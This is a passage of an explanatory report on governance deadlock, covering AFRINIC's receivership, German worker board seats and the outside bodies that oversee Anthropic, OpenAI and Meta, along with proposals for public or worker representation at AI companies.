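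AFRINIC's own failures had also weakened it. One academic told the students that insiders had improperly allocated addresses and profited from them well before the dispute. The chief executive's contract ran out with no plan for a successor. The board needed five of its eight directors for a quorum, and by 2022 it had fewer than five.

Losing the quorum made it harder for AFRINIC to defend itself. According to *AFRINIC is not undergoing liquidation*, a message on an ICANN mailing list, Cloud Innovation argued that AFRINIC's lawyers could not represent the organization because a board of only four directors had hired them, and the court agreed. AFRINIC needed an election to get a working board, but the lawsuits were preventing it from holding one.

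#### Receivership and two elections

On 12 September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius placed AFRINIC in receivership, under which a court-appointed outsider looks after its affairs. CircleID's *Afrinic Faces Receivership Amidst Legal Battles* (2023) reports that this followed an injunction won by a South African firm, so Cloud Innovation was not the only company to take the registry to court. According to ICANN (2023), the receiver had to preserve AFRINIC as it was, hold a board election and arrange for a new chief executive.

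The election did not begin until June 2025, under a second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee. By then people were already fighting over who would control the result. In April the Mauritian company register had listed Cloud Innovation as a "registered member" of AFRINIC, a status under company law that no other resource member had. The committee that vetted candidates included nobody from Africa. ICANN asked the court to replace it, and an association of Tanzanian internet providers obtained a temporary order delaying the vote.

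On 19 June the court dismissed both challenges. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that the judge found ICANN had no standing to bring its case and was not "acting reasonably and responsibly". The receiver also had to tell members that Cloud Innovation's listing as a registered member was an error.

In-person voting on 23 June quickly broke down over powers of attorney, which let one person vote for another. A member could carry only five proxies, but the organizers accepted unlimited powers of attorney at the venue. At least one was unauthorized, according to an open letter from ICANN (2025). Dabee suspended the election, lifted the suspension hours later and then annulled the vote. The court gave him until 30 September to hold another.

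On 11 July Cloud Innovation announced that it had asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. It argued that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks AFRINIC serves. The Prime Minister of Mauritius responded by having AFRINIC designated a "declared company", a special status under the country's Companies Act. Members voted again online from 10 to 12 September and elected eight directors, giving AFRINIC its first full board in more than three years.

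#### Who was trying to control AFRINIC

ICANN wrote that it was "very concerned" that certain entities might be trying to capture AFRINIC for personal gain. It pointed to the petition to dissolve the registry and to reports that somebody was asking members to sign broad powers of attorney. It also said that the Number Resource Society, a campaign group with ties to Lu, wanted holders to own their addresses as property. The new board made a similar case in March 2026, when AFRINIC told its members that Cloud Innovation was challenging the September election, opposing the end of the receivership, trying to stop new address allocations and objecting to any change in the bylaws.

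Lu describes his aims differently. In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (2022), he wrote that his quarrel was with "the current leadership of AFRINIC" and that his business depended on the registry system. In *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, he argues that registries should keep accurate records of addresses without deciding where holders may use them or whether they may sell them, and on this view it was AFRINIC that overreached.

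His side also accuses governments of taking over AFRINIC. BTW Media, which has published Cloud Innovation's side of the dispute, reports that the Mauritian government told the receiver to annul the June vote although no court had found fraud. It also considers the September election invalid. A South African litigant complained in a comment on Internet Governance Project's *AFRINIC Receivership* (2023) that the other regional registries were helping an intergovernmental body gain power over AFRINIC's board. John Curran, who then chaired the registries' joint organization, denied this and said they had always supported elections by members.

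Each side has some evidence. Cloud Innovation has an obvious financial interest in a registry that cannot reclaim its addresses, and its objections to ending the receivership and changing the bylaws would prolong the stalemate. But the courts granted some of its requests, and it was reasonable to ask for proof before the receiver threw out an election. The receiver told members that he could not formally report the extent of the irregularities. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, criticized both sides, accusing Lu's organization of sometimes buying votes and calling ICANN's intervention in court "a lamentable over-reach".

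#### AFRINIC in late 2026

More than a year after the election, AFRINIC had a board but was still in receivership. Dabee applied to end it on 8 October 2025, and Cloud Innovation objected. The board needed the receiver's consent to appoint Mike Silber as chief executive from January 2027, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026).

The dispute over the company register had also resumed, with an entry dated 9 October 2026 again listing Cloud Innovation as a member. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, explains that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC relies on the ruling eight days later that Cloud Innovation was only a resource member. The receiver demanded the entry's removal on 29 October. The entry matters because company-law members may be able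 to appoint directors regardless of how resource members vote.

The petition to dissolve AFRINIC was also still pending. CircleID's article on the case cites an unnamed judge who expected the petition to return to court in February 2027, but the article's author found no published order setting that date.

AFRINIC's staff nonetheless maintained services throughout the years without a board, and the registry recorded a surplus of about $1.4 million for 2025. In November 2026, members discussed address management and the registry's governance at an AFRINIC policy meeting in Cape Town (Tredger, 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*).

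In 2023 the Internet Governance Project argued that receivership showed the resilience of private internet governance, because a court could replace failed leadership while services continued. Services did continue, but the election took two years, although the project had expected an expedited process. During that time the members had no elected board to hold accountable, and an official they had not chosen made the decisions.

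### Worker seats and the German casting vote

Germany has much longer experience of putting two potentially hostile blocs on the same board. Its larger companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the executives, can dismiss them, and approves major decisions. Since 1976, workers in most companies with more than 2,000 employees have elected half of the supervisory board.

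An even split between shareholders' and workers' representatives could deadlock the board permanently, so the law gives the chair a casting vote. Electing a chair takes two-thirds of the board. If no candidate gets that many votes, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the workers' representatives choose the deputy. If a board vote is tied, the members vote again, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair has two votes. On a board of twenty, a united shareholder side therefore wins 11 to 10. The workers' side can win only if at least one shareholder representative joins it, and its own members may not vote together, because one of its seats goes to a representative of managerial staff.

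Coal and steel companies have used another method since 1951. Workers and shareholders have equal numbers of seats, and a neutral member acceptable to both sides can break a tie.

#### The 1994 reform

Economists have long disputed whether worker directors harm companies. Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers would use their power to consume a company's assets, so investors would stop funding it. This is a hold-up problem. Suppose a company spends €100 million on a factory that will earn €130 million. If workers can demand half of that once the factory exists, the company gets back only €65 million, so it would be better off not building it.

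A legal change in Germany allowed a test of this. Until 1994, nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of the supervisory board. A reform abolished this duty for small corporations founded after 10 August 1994 but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. The two groups should be much alike except for the worker directors. As a further check, the study compared limited liability companies founded at the same times, whose rules had not changed.

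| Outcome | Estimated effect of giving workers a third of the seats |
|---|---|
| Wages | 0.4% to 2.3% higher, with effects above 4% unlikely |
| Workers' share of the company's income | About 3 percentage points lower, from 73%, but possibly zero |
| Value added per worker | 2% to 8% higher |
| Fixed capital, such as buildings and machines | Higher |
| Profitability | No evidence of a change |
| Revenue and employment | No evidence of a fall |

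The main result is that worker directors neither raised wages noticeably nor discouraged investment. It is less clear how much they increased investment. A summary of the research by Jäger and colleagues puts long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% higher, but two of the economists, Jäger and Schoefer, later wrote in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026) that companies with worker directors have "if anything, slightly higher capital intensity".

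Evidence from other countries is similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, which raised wages slightly and labor productivity more. A study of large French companies after a 2015 reform found much the same, even though French labor relations are more hostile. A comparison of ten major reforms across Europe found no significant effect on wages or economic growth, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

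#### What minority seats can show about stronger powers

Worker directors with a third of the seats cannot block a decision, because the other two-thirds can outvote them. Jäger and Schoefer list this as one reason for the small effects they found. They add that many European companies already consult their workers informally, and that unions and labor law may already deal with problems that worker directors could otherwise solve.

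The research is therefore good evidence that an outside seat does not necessarily deter investors or slow a company down, but poor evidence about the effects of a veto or a majority. Worker directors who could block a new factory might bargain much harder over wages, which might create the hold-up problem. Most of the companies in the 1994 study also had fewer than 500 employees.

Some research covers stronger powers, but its designs are weaker. In a 1981 study, Jan Svejnar compared coal and steel, where workers got equal representation in 1951, with other industries and found that wages were about 6% higher in coal and steel. But he used industry averages, and coal and steel may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their boards. Studies of the 2,000-employee threshold compare boards where workers hold half of the seats with boards where they hold a third. These studies do not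 test full equality, because the chair's casting vote still lets shareholders win.

Votes on German supervisory boards are often unanimous. Perhaps worker and shareholder directors settle their differences before the meeting, in which case workers may influence decisions without winning a contested vote. Or worker directors may go along with decisions because they know they would lose. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct.

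Workers also have a reason for restraint that other outsiders may lack, because they lose their jobs if the company fails. A group representing the company's neighbors or the wider public might accept large company losses to prevent a small risk to itself. The German results are therefore weak evidence of how such a group would use a board seat.

### Rules that prevent a stall

Organizations can write rules in advance for each kind of failure. Every such rule takes some power or protection away from somebody.

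#### A default when somebody uses a veto

An organization's constituencies would hardly dare to reject its budget if doing so shut it down. ICANN's bylaws avoid this problem with a caretaker budget, which applies automatically until a new budget takes effect and leaves out whatever the Empowered Community rejected. The chief financial officer bases it on ICANN's existing operations. It must let ICANN meet its legal obligations, respond to emergencies and avoid the waste of stopping work it would soon have to restart.

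When a budget is rejected, ICANN's caretaker budget continues existing work, which strengthens the negotiating position of groups that want to keep what the organization already does, including its mistakes. Suppose ICANN spends $140 million a year and the board proposes $150 million, including $10 million for a new program. Groups that oppose the program can get what they want by rejecting the budget. But a group that wants to cancel an existing $10 million program gains nothing from a rejection, because the caretaker budget keeps paying for it.

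A harsher default puts more pressure on both sides to compromise. When the US Congress fails to pass a funding bill, federal agencies without money have to suspend much of their work. That gives politicians a strong reason to settle, but people who need the agencies' services suffer in the meantime.

#### Deadlines

A deadline keeps decisions moving only if the rules state what happens when it passes. Under ICANN's bylaws, if the deadline passes without a response, an ordinary amendment takes effect but a fundamental one fails. At AFRINIC, the receiver missed his deadline to hold an election, and the court gave him a new one.

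Short deadlines favor groups with permanent staff over volunteers, such as the ALAC's, who have to consult people in many countries.

#### Casting votes

A casting vote guarantees a result but makes the blocs unequal. In Germany, it gives shareholders the final decision. A neutral member treats the two sides more equally, but one person then decides the most divisive questions, and the sides may deadlock over who that person should be.

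Boards face a similar choice about how to count absent members. ICANN's board can usually act by a majority of the directors present, so it can keep working when some are away. For policies that substantially affect outsiders, it needs the votes of nine of its sixteen directors, a majority of the full board, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This protects the public from policies made by a handful of directors, but it also makes it easier for directors to block a policy by staying away.

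#### Interim directors

AFRINIC might have avoided receivership if someone had been able to fill its empty board seats quickly. Under German law, a court can appoint missing members of a supervisory board that has lost its quorum. At ICANN, an interim board would take over if the Empowered Community recalled the directors. Interim directors keep an organization running, but they may be slow to leave, and the constituencies may not have chosen them.

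Another solution is to let directors stay until somebody replaces them, as Delaware law does. Those directors could then postpone the election, so Delaware lets any stockholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to order an overdue annual meeting. The stockholders who take part in that meeting count as a quorum however few they are, so a boycott cannot prevent the election. However, this means a small minority may choose the board.

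Staggered terms reduce the risk of losing every director at once. AFRINIC's bylaws spread its elections over three years, but in the annulled election all eight seats had three-year terms, so they would have expired together. ICANN suggested giving some of the new directors one-year or two-year terms to restore the rotation. But staggered terms also make members wait longer if they want to replace the whole board.

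#### Arbitration

An organization can require its members to take disputes to arbitrators instead of a local court. Several experts interviewed by Barhoumi and colleagues thought an independent body of this kind could have helped AFRINIC. It might have decided the dispute over Cloud Innovation's addresses without freezing the registry's accounts.

Under arbitration, members would give up some of the protection of ordinary courts, including the courts' power to stop an abusive board quickly. Arbitration might not have prevented the petition to dissolve AFRINIC, because only a court can order the compulsory winding-up of a company. If the organization pays or appoints the arbitrators, its critics may not trust them.

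#### Short lists of reserved decisions

The simplest way to reduce stalled decisions is to require agreement on fewer decisions. Suppose an organization makes 100 important decisions a year, and five parties each independently support 90% of them. If all 100 need unanimous agreement, about 41 will fail. If only five decisions need it and a board can make the other 95, about two will fail.

A fixed list of powers can miss important decisions because nobody can predict them all. The Empowered Community's list left out registry contracts, so the Community had no veto over the sale of .org. A broader phrase, such as "any decision of major public importance", would have covered that sale, but the board and the constituencies would then have had to argue, possibly in court, about which decisions were important enough.

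## Who holds outside authority at AI companies now

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a separate body the legal power to choose company directors, Anthropic through a special class of shares and OpenAI through a controlling nonprofit. Meta has promised to obey an outside board, but only about individual posts on its social networks.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the company's founders control the vote on the other three.

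The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors |
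| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors |

A majority of the seven founders decides how the single Class F share votes, so four people can win an ordinary stockholder vote even if every other stockholder opposes them. Their control barely depends on how much of Anthropic they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that a company fund's 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic. Those figures imply that the seven together own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

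The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for investors to replace directors quickly.

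#### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When the trust later added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, Anthropic said the trustees made their choice "in consultation with Anthropic". Neither account gives users, workers, civil society groups or governments any part in choosing or dismissing trustees.

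The trust had four members in October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

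Trustees who could later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its management, and the rule against owning shares doesn't remove that reason. Cuéllar's move doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

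The trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Members of the public are therefore not beneficiaries and lack a beneficiary's usual right to sue trustees who neglect their duties.

#### What the trustees can do

The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board. They do not run the company, and the directors they appoint owe their duties to Anthropic. In 2023 the company said it expected the trustees to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure its leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

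The trust's power over a particular decision is less clear. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the charter in force shortly before the listing. The charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumed that the trust could then act through its directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German, credits the trust with power to block important decisions. If the trust has only a right to notice, which is much weaker than a veto, it would have to persuade its four directors to stop a release, or replace them in time. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly left such decisions to the board.

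The trust also needs to use the power it has. The directors it chose first became a majority of the board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined, as Anthropic announced. In May another of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. According to loops, the trust had still not replaced him in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees therefore had no majority for about five months, although they could have restored it by filling one seat.

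The trust gives outsiders more power over Anthropic's board, but it has also made it easier for an insider to help nominate directors. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

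#### Who can change the trust's powers

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes to the trust with either the board or the other stockholders. It also created a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, because it considered the trust an experiment that might go wrong. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

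According to loops, the pre-listing charter had no such override and required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its special stock into ordinary shares. The post inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published. Four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is less secure than ICANN's Empowered Community, because the trustees could lose a dispute to people who all work for the company the trust oversees. The founders would need the employees' support to overrule the trust. But many AI company employees are paid partly in shares, so they may have a financial reason to side with the founders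 against a costly delay.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and, Stokel-Walker reports, held 26% of its equity. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so it has more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which controls four of seven board seats. However, the Foundation's own directors choose their successors, and no outside group can vote them out.

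A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirmed the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's authority over the company's board. The memorandum also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

An internal advisory group normally assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can veto this decision, but the company does not need its approval for each model, so the committee has to learn about a problem early enough to act. A veto a month after a model's public release would prevent much less harm, and if the company had let people download the model, it could not get the copies back.

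The memorandum is an agreement with the state, so the state can hold OpenAI to this commitment. Users and workers are not parties to it, so they would have no vote if the attorney general and the company agreed to weaken the committee.

#### Directors with seats on both boards

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the company released a model that caused serious harm, and the Foundation had to decide whether to dismiss the directors who had allowed it, people on both boards would be judging themselves. They would also know that the Foundation's stake and the money it can give away grow with the company's value. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

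OpenAI has taken some steps to limit the overlap between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can learn what the company plans without sharing responsibility for approving it. But Kolter and Christiano still need support from other Foundation directors to dismiss anyone, and many of those directors sit on both boards.

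Aprill thought the settlement was stronger than earlier plans that would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. She also warned that it was hard to know how well the company was governed, because it has to publish so little. *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), suggests that a company should name the person who can stop a release, and either show that someone has used or tested that authority or admit that nobody has.

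#### The firing of Sam Altman

A legal power can fail in practice, as happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

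An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the dismissal is a poor test of whether a board could stop a dangerous release. It does show that the right to dismiss someone is worth less when the organization cannot work without that person's supporters. The directors had the votes, but they could not have run OpenAI without its staff. ICANN's constituencies would face a milder form of this problem if they recalled the board, and Anthropic's trustees could face a severe form if they set their directors against seven founders who have worked together for years.

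### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta runs Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds a majority of the stockholder votes, and no outside body chooses any of its directors. Since 2020, however, Meta has let an independent Oversight Board rule on disputes over individual posts. Users can appeal to it after Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta can also refer cases.

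Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also make policy recommendations. Meta must respond to them publicly but may reject them.

In 2024, the Oversight Board made a binding decision that Meta could leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. The board also called the company's policy on manipulated media incoherent and recommended a new one. Meta did not have to follow the recommendation, but it agreed to label much more AI-generated material. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized how hastily the company had announced these changes, but had no power to stop them.

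Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other original members. The board now leads the selection of new members, and the trustees of a separate Meta-funded trust formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for a decision on a case. Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members must all agree to change the board's charter. These rules make individual members fairly independent, though Meta still decides whether to provide more money when funds run low.

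*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) calls the Oversight Board a "vital proof of concept" for independent bodies that settle questions companies struggle with. Rose used to work on governance at Meta, so he knows the system well but is not a neutral judge of it. The board shows that a large company will accept outside rulings it dislikes when each one costs little, but a ruling against releasing a new AI model could cost billions of dollars. Appeals also suit posts better than models, because Meta can restore or delete a post after a ruling, whereas a model may do damage before anyone hears the case.

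### Public deliberation that companies run

AI companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. The companies remain free to ignore this advice.

| Exercise | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on AI chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | A report on their opinions before and after discussion |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
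| OpenAI's grants for "democratic inputs", 2023 | Ten teams, which received $100,000 each | Prototype methods for consulting the public |
| OpenAI's survey on model behavior, 2025 | Just over 1,000 people in several countries | Some changes to its published rules for models |
| Anthropic's study of what people want from AI | 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Material for the company's research and reports |

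Meta ran its forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab recruits a sample meant to resemble the population and surveys the participants. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and take the same survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how their views change as they learn more, which an ordinary poll cannot measure. Rose reports that this work has grown into a program involving several companies.

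Anthropic's exercise was more directly connected to a model. The company trains Claude using a list of principles called a "constitution." Participants suggested 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's suggestions. Researchers turned those with broad support into a public constitution, which overlapped with the company's own by about half. They then trained a model on each constitution. The two models performed similarly on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

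Anthropic did not replace its own constitution with the public one, but it later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. A small group of experts might have missed that principle. But the participants could not have required Anthropic to add it, and they had no say over the public principles that the company left out.

In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked people to rank possible answers to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the changes their rankings suggested and rejected or postponed others. The company chose the questions, interpreted the results and decided which disagreements mattered.

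A larger study is not necessarily more representative. In its annual report on its public benefit mission, Anthropic (2026) describes a study of 81,000 people, all of whom used Claude. The study therefore could not show the views of people who avoid AI or cannot afford it. A random sample of a thousand members of the public would cover them better. Participants in either kind of study cannot appeal, demand a reason or vote anyone out if the company acts against their views.

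Rose writes that companies and governments treated many early consultations as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their main decisions. He wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to apply them. The hard choices often come in applying them. Participants may agree that a chatbot should respect people's freedom and protect them from harm, but somebody still has to decide what it tells a teenager who asks about extreme dieting.

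### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Outsiders also examine models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access at the same level as employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. That access could let evaluators discover much more than they could from outside. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything."

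On 15 September, OpenAI said the biggest AI companies were working on a body to set common standards, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

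*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. The fullest account of what followed, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Their working group planned for the authority to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also define how companies should carry out safety promises they had already made.

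As of late September, the working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. Some members wanted more testing than the government's AI standards center could provide. The group was considering former officials from the Trump and Biden administrations as leaders, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. It did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing them.

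The companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. A voluntary AI authority would lack this power over its members, so an AI company that disliked a ruling might leave. Stan reports that the plan did not include enforcement powers.

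FINRA also gives the public a larger role than the AI plan has so far. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on its board, although the board, rather than investors, chooses them.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published before the details emerged, argued that governments should accept the companies' offer of common standards if civil society and governments help write the standards and companies have to follow them. It recommended that the rules cover competition and the treatment of users as well as technical safety. It cited as precedents the international standards on money laundering and bank capital, which began as agreements among governments but carry real penalties. In September, 21 countries and the European Union also called for international oversight of the most capable AI.

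A seat for a consumer group would matter little if companies could ignore the standards it helped write. But if companies alone wrote binding standards, they could use those standards to exclude smaller rivals.

### Trustees for the public and representatives of it

No group of users, workers, civil society organizations or governments elects or removes a director at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's employees come closest, since their special shares carry a vote on a few matters, but they do not use those shares to choose directors. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares can vote as investors, but the founders of Anthropic and Meta can outvote them.

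The people with outside authority over these companies are better described as trustees for the public than as its representatives. They are required to consider the public's interests under the organization's rules, but insiders or earlier trustees chose them. Representatives are chosen by the people they represent and can lose their seats if those people are dissatisfied. At ICANN, for example, the constituency that nominated a director can begin the process of removing that director.

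Trustees have some advantages over elected representatives. Nobody can take over Anthropic's trust by signing up thousands of friendly voters, as national campaigns did in ICANN's 2000 election. Trustees can be experts who would never run for office, and they can support an unpopular precaution without worrying about the next vote. This may matter a great deal if they have to delay a product millions of people want.

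The main disadvantage is that the public cannot correct a bad choice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. People who share his concern can publish it, but they cannot vote for or against trustees.

When a few insiders choose the trustees, they may also keep choosing from the same small group. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees in 2023, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, and was on the list of possible scientific advisers to the new standards authority. His expertise explains why all three would want him. But if the same experts oversee competing companies and help set the industry's standards, a mistaken view they share could go unnoticed in all of those places.

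California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its memorandum. As an elected official, the attorney general has the clearest public mandate of any outsider, but most ChatGPT users cannot vote in California.

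## Proposals to seat civil society, workers, users and the public at AI companies

Several proposals would let workers, users or the public oversee AI companies directly instead of relying on trustees chosen by insiders. A stakeholder council or a workers' chamber would share power inside a company. A global citizens' assembly would put pressure on all the companies from outside. *The Last Vote*, a proposed framework, would give stakeholder groups a legal veto over high-risk systems.

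### A stakeholder council

The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that helped Anthropic run its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. In the Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein suggest that an AI company could set up a rotating council of experts and members of the public. The company might refer its most contentious questions to the council, which could consult users or people around the world before making proposals to the board. *Shared Code* leaves open how to choose the members and whether the company must follow the council's proposals.

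One proposed way to connect the council to the company is to give the council a board seat. The other directors could outvote the council's director, who would owe duties to the company and not to the council. If the board rejected the council's advice, the council could do little except publish its objections.

The other way is a contract like the arrangement between Meta and its Oversight Board. A contract could make the council's decisions binding, but if managers decide which questions to refer, they can withhold the ones that could cost the company the most. The contract could prevent this by requiring them to refer every model above a stated level of capability. Schneider and his colleagues also suggest giving an outside organization a golden share, which would let it stop specific violations of the company's mission without waiting for a referral.

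They also propose "evaluation juries" of experts, who would score how severe a social harm is when test results leave this unclear. A jury might judge how serious it is that a chatbot encourages lonely people to spend more time with it. A company could use such juries without giving up any authority.

### A second chamber for workers

In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at UCLouvain in Belgium, proposed that investors choose one chamber of a company's governing body and workers elect the other. Important decisions, including the choice of top managers, would need a majority in both. She argues that workers live under a company's rules much as citizens live under a state's, and that many states gave ordinary people a share of power by adding a second chamber to one that the propertied classes controlled.

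Suppose a model release needs a majority in both an investors' chamber of 15 and a workers' chamber of 20. If the investors support it by 13 to 2 and the workers oppose it by 11 to 9, the release fails despite having 22 of the 35 votes (63%). Worker directors in most German companies cannot block a decision this way, so research on them is a poor guide to how a workers' chamber would behave at an AI company.

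The result would also depend on who counts as a worker. AI companies rely on highly paid engineers, support staff, and contractors who label data and test models. Schneider and his colleagues want to include as many of them as possible. They also point to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. Such shares give employees binding votes, but they favor the best-paid. An engineer with 50,000 shares would have 500,000 votes and a technician with 500 shares would have 5,000, whereas a workers' chamber could give each of them one vote.

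Ferreras co-founded Democratic Intelligence, which coordinated a conference on worker voice in AI labs, scheduled for 20 November 2026 at the Palace of Westminster in London. Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) lists Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, as host and research centers at Oxford and Harvard as convenors. The conference offered 100 places to policymakers, lab staff, unions and scholars. It was to end with a public pledge, at a session where Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labor minister, was due to speak. A pledge might win support from unions and legislators, but employees would still need a law, a charter amendment or a contract to get a vote.

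### A global assembly on the pace of AI

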